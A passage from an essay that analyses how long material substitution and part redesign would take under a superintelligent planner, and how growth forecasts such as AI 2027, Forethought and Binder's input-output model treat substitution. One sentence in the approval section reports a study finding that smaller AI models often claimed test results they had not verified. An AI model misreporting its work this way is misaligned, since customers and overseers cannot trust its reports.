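| Mass-produced | A factory can make it consistently | Magnets with less dysprosium |

Human engineers developed the magnets in the last row before the current generation of AI. *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) says that a material often takes 20 years or more to develop. The AI materials above have gone through the early part of that process much faster than the later part.

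### Simulated tests

Engineers already replace many physical tests with simulations. For example, they predict whether a bracket will bend too far by dividing a computer model of it into thousands of small pieces and calculating the forces between them. They can try a hundred shapes in the time it would take to make one. Simulation works well when the equations and the material's properties are known. AI makes it faster by setting up the models and estimating results that would otherwise take long calculations.

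Simulating a failure requires data about that failure. If a bracket breaks after 100,000 loads at twice its normal stress, that one result isn't enough to calculate its life in normal use, however much computing is available. The bracket would last 1.6 million loads (2⁴ × 100,000) if its life falls with the fourth power of the stress, but 25.6 million if it falls with the eighth. A second test at 1.5 times the normal stress could show which is right, because the bracket would last about 316,000 loads in the first case and about a million in the second. After that, engineers can simulate many other brackets made of the same metal without breaking any.

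Regulators set a similar limit, accepting analysis in place of physical tests only where tests or experience support it. US rules require airliner seats to pass crash tests at up to 16 times the force of gravity. A manufacturer may substitute a computer analysis only if it is based on crash tests of a similar seat. For an airliner's structure, the rules accept analysis alone only for types of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Engineers call this certification by analysis. European rules also allow simulation for some car approvals once the manufacturer has shown that its results match those of physical tests.

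Simulation saves the most testing when the substitute is close to something engineers have already tested. A new bracket in a familiar alloy may need almost no new tests, while an unfamiliar alloy needs enough tests to show how it breaks. A planner could prepare for shortages by testing many possible substitutes in advance, which would widen the range of designs for which regulators could trust its simulations.

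Failures that nobody has put into the model are a harder problem. A simulation of heat and stress in Sumitomo Bakelite's new chip plastic could have been perfectly accurate and still missed the acid that formed inside it. A planner that knew the chemistry of red phosphorus might have thought to include the acid, but it would then have needed measurements of how fast the acid formed.

### Approval and retooling

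AI could write a test report in seconds and answer the customer's questions as they came up. This would speed up approval only if the customer believed the report. Shah and colleagues found that smaller models often claimed results they hadn't verified, so a customer would want the raw measurements or an independent check. Proofs are easier to accept because anyone can run the proof checker. Since 2011, aviation standards have allowed proofs to replace some software tests, although developers must still test the program on the actual flight computer.

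The factory then needs tools for the new design. Drexler argues that designing production machinery is often a costly bottleneck and that AI will start to remove it. He pictures products, the machines that make them and their factories being designed together. A designer could then change a part to suit existing machine tools, or change a machine to handle a part that is easier to get. In today's supply chains, different companies make these decisions, and each treats the others' designs as fixed.

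Drexler thinks the machines would mostly be simple. Suppose a product needs 1,000 separate motions. A manufacturer could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots, or a chain of 1,000 devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much product per dollar.

A specialised chain is harder to adapt. After the Aisin fire, Toyota's suppliers relied on general machining centres because they couldn't wait for new special-purpose machines. A planner that expected frequent substitutions might therefore keep some slower, more flexible machines, or build its chains from modules it could rearrange. AI can write the programs for machine tools almost immediately, but somebody still has to make the parts for new machines and assemble them.

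### Learning more from each experiment

A superintelligent planner might also need fewer experiments. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, has suggested that it might learn perhaps ten times as much as people do from each experiment or each robot it builds.

Davidson was discussing Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If N is the number of units built so far, cost is proportional to N^(−b), where b measures how fast the industry learns. A planner that learns ten times as much per unit has the costs normally reached after 10N units. Its costs drop once, by a factor of 10^b, and then fall by the usual percentage with each doubling. If costs normally halve after two doublings, b is 0.5 and the one-time reduction is about 68%. In Davidson's illustration, an economy would reach a given growth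 rate with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion.

One objection is that this treats intelligence as a head start on the learning curve, when it might also make the curve steeper. Modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first attempt because they understand forces and can measure the rope's strength, while people without that knowledge might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson replied that if the curve were permanently steeper, the planner's advantage would grow without limit as production increased, from ten times to more than a thousand, and that it isn't clear why this would happen. But he allowed that better methods could produce a very large advantage, as the scientific method did. Neither Davidson nor the objector had data on machines that learn this well.

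How long a redesign takes depends a lot on how well the experimenter chooses the tests. If a factory has made 1,000 small changes and one of them ruins the product, finding it by undoing them one at a time takes about 500 trials on average. Undoing half of the suspect changes and checking whether the fault disappears halves the list each time, so ten trials are enough. If each trial takes a week, the search takes ten weeks instead of nearly ten years. A clever planner could finish in one week by numbering the changes in binary and running all ten trials at once, one for each digit.

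Ten is also the minimum, because a trial that gives only a yes or no can at best halve the list. To do better, the planner would have to measure more than pass or fail. The method also fails if several changes together cause the fault. Some tests are slow because they require many chips. Showing that fewer than 1% of chips are faulty takes about 231 chips, however intelligent the planner is, unless another measurement, such as a slow rise in leakage current, can identify the weak ones early.

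The evidence from current AI is mixed. In the laboratory comparison of chemists and models, neither was noticeably more successful with unknown materials after seeing the first round's results. This may reflect the limits of the models of the time, or how little information one round provides, more than what a much better scientist could learn.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A planner may also lack knowledge that exists only in people's heads. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could run the whole economy that supports them. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

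Lee proposes a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could easily take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that AI companies will train their systems on this kind of work because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that a generally intelligent system could read the textbooks, try things, do badly at first and work out the rest. Lee agrees that people will push to train AI on this work, at least on the profitable tasks that hold back chip production.

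The first reply is strongest for famous bottlenecks such as advanced chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of products further up the supply chain, which offer less incentive to train an AI on each one. Nexperia's diodes are one example. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such cases, just as general AI models learned many kinds of office work at once.

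A redesign makes the second reply more important. When a factory switches to a new material or process, nobody has tacit knowledge of it yet, so there is nobody to imitate. Even Intel's engineers struggled with this, which is why the company limited changes between its factories. A planner would have to discover the new settings by running the machines. It could share each discovery with every factory the same day, which human workers can't do, but it would still have to learn from mistakes at the first factory.

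### An 18-month redesign

The combined effect is easiest to see with numbers. Take a redesign that lasts 18 months because the first version fails its tests and the engineers have to try again. Each round takes three months of design, two months to make samples and three months for three tests, one after another. Approval and retooling add two months at the end:

2 × (3 + 2 + 3) + 2 = 18

Design takes six of the 18 months. If AI makes design instant, the other steps still take 12 months, so the project is only 1.5 times as fast. Further gains have to come from shortening those steps.

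| Change | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × (3 + 2 + 3) + 2 | 18 |
| Instant design | 2 × (2 + 3) + 2 | 12 |
| Instant design, tests in parallel | 2 × (2 + 1) + 2 | 8 |
| Instant design, one round | 2 + 3 + 2 | 7 |
| Instant design, tests in parallel, one round | 2 + 1 + 2 | 5 |

Once design is instant, getting it right the first time saves another five months, nearly as much as instant design saves. Better simulation and more learning per experiment help most here. Running tests in parallel takes more samples and equipment but no extra intelligence, and human engineers could do more of it today if someone paid for it.

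A planner that can't be sure which design will work could test several at once. If each version has a 50% chance of passing, the average project needs two rounds, as in the example. If every round tests five different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), and the average falls to 1.03 rounds. The project then takes just over five months, but each round needs five times as many samples.

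That calculation assumes that the five versions fail for unrelated reasons. If all five use the same new plastic, and it slowly turns to acid, they will fail together. The planner would do better to make at least one version from a different plastic, even if its simulations rated that version slightly worse.

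## How models of rapid industrial growth treat substitution

Cutting a redesign from 18 months to five matters far more in an economy that doubles every year than in one that grows by 2%. Several forecasts project growth as fast as yearly doubling after superintelligence. They rarely discuss redesign, but they all make some assumption about σ, the elasticity of substitution, because a forecaster has to decide what happens to total output when one input grows more slowly than the rest.

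### A factory's weight in cars

AI 2027 describes a robot economy that begins growing rapidly in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones in which a superintelligent AI plans production and governments waive red tape. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. On their own, the zones would double in size in about a year. Trade with the rest of the economy speeds up their growth, at least while they are small.

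An appendix supports the one-year figure by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of its output. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. If the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 590,000 tons. So the factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and perhaps a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself as quickly.

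Adding up weights in this way assumes an infinite σ, as if a plant could replace a few missing grams of diodes with a few grams of steel. The comparison also leaves out the factories that make the parts the Shanghai factory assembles. Those factories, and the mines and power stations that supply them, would have to double too. The appendix offers the comparison only as a reference point and describes the whole subject as hard to predict.

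The one-year figure assumes that the robot economy doesn't start to run out of raw materials. According to a footnote, it probably wouldn't. The zones would begin by buying from existing mines, and by the time they needed more, millions of superintelligences would have found new deposits and ways to exploit them, such as robots that mine the seabed and better chemical processes for treating ore. This argument is mostly about new supply and doesn't cover manufactured parts such as chips and valves.

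AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks in converting existing factories, but only as part of a single guess that conversion would go about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War. At that pace, the American synthetic rubber programme would have taken about five months instead of two years, including the construction of 51 plants.

### Dollars of capital

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar figure from dollar values. In 2022, American manufacturers added value worth a little under half of their physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they had. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. After allowing for slow construction and the cost of labour, they estimate that it would take roughly a year or less.

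Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a single robot. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker, it does about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a production cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But the $100,000 figure holds only if the maker can use existing factories, which would soon be full. Building new ones quickly would be expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

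Dollars are a better measure than tons, since a chip counts for more than the same weight of steel. But a dollar total still combines goods that can't replace one another. Davidson and Hadshar say they ignore resource constraints for simplicity. In a footnote, they argue that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth because people got around them by using resources more efficiently, finding substitutes and improving mining. They see no reason for that to change just as robots become capable. They add that the human body is in effect a capable robot made from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen, which suggests that energy rather than materials sets the final limit. They accept that resources could still be a bottleneck before growth reaches that limit.

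The historical argument is good evidence about economies that grow by a few per cent a year. Magnet makers halved their use of dysprosium in three years, enough to offset growth of 26% a year. No large economy has ever grown that fast, so past substitution had plenty of time to work. An economy that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, which substitution at that pace would not offset. A reader of the research note also objected that for most of history people did live close to a resource limit, because good farmland was scarce.

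Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory has to wait for its panels to collect the energy needed to make the next panels. The reply was that nothing in physics requires this to take a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in days. Both points are right. The wait comes from how solar panels are made today, and duckweed shows that some kind of solar collector can be made much faster, though not how long a planner would take to turn that into a power station.

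The later part of the forecast depends much more on σ. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. In the studies of other industries they draw on, hardware costs halved after one to 2.5 doublings of production, while some chemical industries needed as many as ten. If half the cost of a robot is hardware and half is chemicals, then after ten doublings at the fastest hardware rate and the slowest chemical rate, hardware costs fall to about a thousandth of their original level and chemical costs fall to half.

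With fixed recipes, the cost of a robot falls to about a quarter (0.5 × 1/1,024 + 0.5 × 1/2), and nearly all of the remaining cost is chemicals. If σ is 1, producers can shift towards hardware, and the cost falls to 1/45, the geometric average of 1/1,024 and 1/2. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate. An economy that started by doubling every year would therefore double every three months with fixed recipes, but every eight days with a σ of 1. They acknowledge that one kind of capital with slow learning and no alternative could hold back growth.

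### Fixed recipes for 398 sectors

Damon Binder, a researcher whom Davidson and Hadshar thank for suggesting their dollar method, worked it out in far more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Official input-output tables for the United States in 2017 show what each of 398 sectors bought from every other sector. Binder combined them with data on machines and buildings, and calculated how fast the whole system could grow if robots and computers did all the work. The central equation is

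x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each sector's annual output in dollars. For each dollar of a sector's output, A gives the goods used up, D gives the goods that replace worn-out capital, and B gives the stock of capital needed. The growth rate g is the same for all sectors. The equation has no term for consumption, so all output goes to the three uses on the right.

For example, suppose an economy produces a single good. Each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement machinery, and requires a capital stock of 50 cents. That leaves 40 cents for new capital, so the capital stock grows at 0.40/0.50, or 0.8 per year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles in 0.693/0.8 years, or just over ten months.

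With 398 sectors, the growth rate also depends on their relative sizes, and Binder looks for the mix that allows the fastest growth. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to about 17%, and metal production from 0.6% to nearly 7%, while most consumer services disappear. The growth rate is 0.79 per year if factories run around the clock with realistic downtime. Higher mining and energy costs reduce it to 0.70, and construction lags reduce it further to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If people also consume a large share of output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years.

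Each sector's inputs per unit of output are fixed in the model, so the elasticity of substitution between sectors (σ) is 0. A sector that uses 5 cents of steel per dollar of output needs the same amount of steel per unit of output even if the price of steel changes. This is the most pessimistic assumption possible about substitution between sectors, and the economy still doubles in about a year. Optimists who defend that figure therefore need every sector to be able to expand at the same pace, but they don't need a high σ.

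Binder tests this for mining by raising the capital that mines need per unit of output, since fast growth would use up the best deposits. Without that increase, the growth rate is 0.79.

| Mines affected | Twice the capital | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Even if copper and similar mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth would hardly slow, because they are a small part of the economy. But this calculation assumes that the planner can always get the copper by spending more on mines. For dysprosium, Binder imagines digging up 50 to 100 times as much other rare-earth material as dysprosium and storing or discarding the excess. That is physically possible and would not be extravagant in an economy with very cheap labour.

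Extra spending may not secure enough iridium. The world produces only seven to eight tonnes a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kg per gigawatt, so a year's supply would cover around 19 gigawatts. Binder thinks metals like iridium would severely constrain particular uses once the economy is five times its present size, and suggests another type of electrolyser that doesn't need them. He mentions this substitution when discussing metals but doesn't include it in the equation.

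Oil is the only input he replaces in the calculation itself. An economy five times as large would need more oil than remains, so he moves industry to electricity. This substitute removes the shortage but ties up more capital than oil, and growth falls to 0.45 per year with solar power and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power.

### Getting to the right mix

The second part of Binder's series models how long today's economy would take to become balanced for growth, at which point it could double in a year. The model now limits each sector's output to the capacity of existing plants, and a planner decides which plants to run and what to build. People keep consuming as much as they do today.

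Machinery and metal production double within months because they start out small. Electricity and other utilities grow more slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital. They take 2.4 years to double if plants run around the clock and new capital works immediately, or four to five years with plausible lags and savings rates. The second doubling is much quicker because the economy is by then close to the best mix.

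This stage has bottlenecks. Saving more than about 70% of income speeds growth almost no further, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse saves a few months at most, because most of them are still in use and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building a steel mill.

### Recipes from 1947

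The third part drops the assumption of fixed recipes. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save expensive labour. If robots and computers did the work for about 8% of current wages, many older methods would become attractive again. A steel mill of 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but used less capital per ton of steel, and capital limits growth in this model.

Binder therefore gives the planner a choice of recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He found 97 sectors, such as electricity and aluminium, whose products are similar enough to compare across at least some of those years. For each product, the planner picks the recipe that allows the fastest growth. It has to take the whole recipe, so choosing an aluminium smelter from 1972 also means using construction methods and law firms from 1972.

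This applies the choice-of-designs argument to real data. However, the choice mainly allows labour to replace machinery, and the robots that supply the labour can only be built from 2017 designs. Robots running a 1947 steel mill would need microcontrollers even though the mill itself does not. The economy could therefore come to depend on fewer kinds of machine and on more chips.

The older methods have worked before, so a planner wouldn't have to discover them, but it would still have to rebuild machines that nobody has made for decades. The calculation includes a construction lag for each industry but no time for redrawing the plans or testing the first products.

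In the third part, Binder assumes that engineers would redesign equipment to be lighter and cheaper, even though it would wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so most of that life is almost worthless compared with having more machines now. Engineers could save less on a foundation, which has to carry its load, or a cable, which has to carry its current, than on an office computer. The AI model Claude estimated the limits for each type of equipment, and Binder says that no measurements support these estimates.

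The savings from running factories without people are easier to believe. Such factories don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year. All the changes together raise it to between 1.7 and 1.8. Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The lags behind these figures leave out much of what delays projects today. Binder removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes that construction goes as fast as the best current examples. He also excludes order backlogs, so a large power transformer counts as three months of work, although buyers now wait years for one. He keeps the physical minimums, including the time needed for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure, chip factories to raise their share of working chips, and crops to grow.

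Leaving out backlogs makes sense for an economy that is already growing steadily, because transformer factories would be growing along with everything else. When growth is just starting, though, a backlog is a sign that existing factories can't meet even today's demand, so it belongs in the transition that the second part describes. That part uses only 71 sectors because the full model takes too long to solve. Transformers share a sector with household appliances, so spare capacity in a refrigerator factory counts as spare capacity for transformers.

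### Weak links made of human work

Chad Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti give bottlenecks a much larger role, and expect much slower growth. In the model that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe, output requires a fixed range of tasks, and σ between tasks is 0.3. Unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for a lack of others. Within a task, machines and people replace each other completely:

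output of task i = ψₖᵢ·Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ·Lᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms use for the task, and the two ψ terms are their productivities. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Machines improve faster than people, so the tasks that people still do become the weak links.

How much this matters depends heavily on σ. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, total output would rise by a factor of

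(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Output would rise by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by half if σ is 0.5, more than triple if σ is 0.75, and become infinite if σ is 1. For software alone, which has a share of 2%, output would rise by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

They choose 0.3 partly because studies of capital and labour usually find values below 1, and σ between tasks should be lower still. They also cite the share of business income that goes to computing equipment, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since around 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. A σ below 1 would predict this fall. Their weakest evidence is their estimate of the speed of past automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT's research tool.

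If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Even this fast case takes off more slowly than the scenarios above, because growth can't explode until machines can do the last tasks that still need humans.

These figures are still changing. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and expected faster growth to add only 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060. In the slower case of the March version, the gain by 2060 is 13%. Other parameters also changed, so the difference doesn't show the effect of σ alone.

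The model treats all capital as a single stock that firms can move from any task to any other, which implies that a steel press could become a chip machine overnight. It therefore sheds little light on how a shortage of one part, such as a diode, would affect production. Once machines do every task, nothing in the model slows growth and income becomes infinite, a sign that the equations leave out copper, land and energy. Although this is the sceptics' best-known model, it is more optimistic about physical inputs than Binder's.

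The model's critics mostly argue about human work. Coey (2026) responds to the January figures in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The most important objection is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which AI companies could multiply much faster than the human population grows, and separating ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI can speed up its own development. Machines might also make people more productive at the tasks they still do, instead of only replacing them. Coey concedes that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model.

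The point about directed research also applies to materials. Researchers began looking for a cobalt-free magnet when cobalt became scarce, and they found one within about six years. Adding such a response to a growth model would raise the elasticity of substitution, σ, over time, but the modeller would still have to choose how many years the response takes.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of the model's structure but expects robots to match typical human workers by around 2030. He discusses a σ of 0.2, lower than in either the January or the March version, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is right about the σ between human tasks and automated ones, but other elasticities can still matter. McCluskey expects later weak links to resemble the energy limits in Binder's work, and how much such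 limits would slow growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy.

### What sectors measured in dollars leave out

Each of these forecasts allows some inputs to replace one another without limit.

| Forecast | Completely interchangeable | Hard to replace | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Every ton of output | Nothing | Doubles in about a year, then faster |
| Forethought | Every dollar of capital | Nothing | Doubles in about a year, later in days or weeks |
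| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, current recipes | Products within a sector | Sectors (σ = 0) | Doubles in about a year |
| The same series, choice of recipes | Products within a sector | Each recipe, though the planner can mix them | Doubles in four to eight months |
| Jones and Tonetti | All machines; people and machines within a task | Tasks (σ = 0.3) | 2.5% growth by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 |

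Binder's fixed recipes, which appear to be the strictest treatment of bottlenecks, apply only between sectors. The American tables put nearly all semiconductors in one sector. If chipmakers sell $1 million less in diodes and $1 million more in AI processors, the sector's output is unchanged, so carmakers still have all the chips they need in the model. The model would therefore miss a shortage like the one that stopped production at Honda's plant in Mexico.

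Finer tables could raise Binder's estimated growth rate rather than lower it. His estimate for round-the-clock operation rises from 0.71 with 71 sectors to 0.79 with 398. A broad sector mixes products that need little capital with products that need a lot, and the planner has to expand them all together. With narrower sectors, the planner can expand only what growth requires. For the same reason, Binder expects finer tables to raise his estimates for other industrial countries, for which he has only 45 sectors.

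These are all rates of steady growth. Even a table with a separate row for every type of diode would have such a rate, because the equation lets all rows expand together. A shortage of a single part is a timing problem that arises when one row starts too small or takes longer to expand than the rest. A transition model would need very narrow sectors to detect it.

The number of rows in a model affects whether it shows shortages. Suppose a robot has 1,000 different parts, and before each doubling of output the planner has to expand the supply of every part or find a replacement. If the planner has an independent 99.9% chance of doing this in time for each part, the chance of doing it for all 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance of getting through five doublings without a shortage is under 1%. A model with one row called "robot parts" would show no shortage, because on average 99.9% of the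 parts arrive.

Optimists can reasonably reply that the planner can put its best designers, test equipment and spare factories to work on the few parts that fail. On average only one of the 1,000 parts fails, and there is a 98% chance that no more than three do. If the second effort on these parts succeeds nine times out of ten, the chance that a given part is still missing falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The chance of having all the parts then rises to 90%, or to 99% if the second effort succeeds 99 times out of 100. A superintelligent planner could also monitor every part continuously, whereas a human manager with thousands of suppliers often learns about a problem only when deliveries stop.

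The reply works only if the second effort is quick and the failures are few and unrelated. If the robot has 40 small motors and all their magnets need dysprosium, a single shortage makes all 40 unavailable. Using the same magnet in every motor simplifies the design but increases this supply risk. A single shortage could also affect every circuit board if they all need a chemical made at one plant.

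### Requalification as part of the lag

A second effort takes time, and a formula from the third part of Binder's series shows what time costs. It describes an economy in which all output becomes new capital after a lag:

1. Each unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year.
2. Output starts work as capital L years after factories produce it. The capital stock at time t therefore grows by r·K(t−L) a year, where K(t−L) is the stock L years earlier.
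3. If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL).
4. Dividing by today's stock gives g = r·e^(−gL).

The growth rate, g, appears on both sides of the equation, so the easiest way to solve it is by trial and error. With r = 2 per year and L = 2 years, g is about 0.60 per year, because 2 × e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.60.

| r (per year) | L (years) | g (per year) | Doubling time |
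|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 4 months |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 10 months |

A lag of two years more than triples the doubling time. With that lag, making every factory twice as productive raises growth from 0.60 to 0.80 per year, while halving the lag raises it to 0.85. When lags are long, much of the capital is not yet operating, and more productive factories add to that idle stock. When lags are much shorter than the doubling time, doubling productivity raises growth more than halving the lag does.

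Binder's lags cover building, installing and shipping, but not requalification, because products never change in his model. If r is 2 and building takes three months, the economy doubles about every six months. If every new generation of machines also needed a redesigned part, and the finished machines had to wait five months for its approval, the lag L would be eight months and the economy would double every eight months. If the wait were 18 months instead, the doubling time would be 13 months.

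This is the worst case, because it assumes that redesign delays every generation of machines. A one-time redesign would cause only one delay. If all growth stopped for five months in an economy that doubles every six months, output would then be a little over half of what it would otherwise have been. An 18-month stop would leave it at about an eighth.

A planner could avoid much of this delay by testing substitutes while factories are still building the machines, or before a shortage begins. In the formula, L runs from the production of materials and machines until the new capital starts work, so five months of tests don't lengthen L if they run alongside nine months of construction. But the planner has to know which part will run short. If the economy doubles every six months, predicting a shortage two years away means predicting what an economy 16 times as large will lack.

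### One technology at a time

None of these forecasts has measured how long substitution takes for particular parts. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI called for studies of individual technologies. It had made a start in 2025 by tracing the supply chains for humanoid robots' components, and concluded that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Production of more established types of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months.

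To cover substitution, such a study would need more data on each part. For the motor in a robot's elbow, it could list how many firms make suitable magnets, how much heavier a motor with ferrite magnets would be, and which other joints would need redesigning to carry the extra weight. It could also list how many months the tests take and how many of those months could overlap with building the factory.
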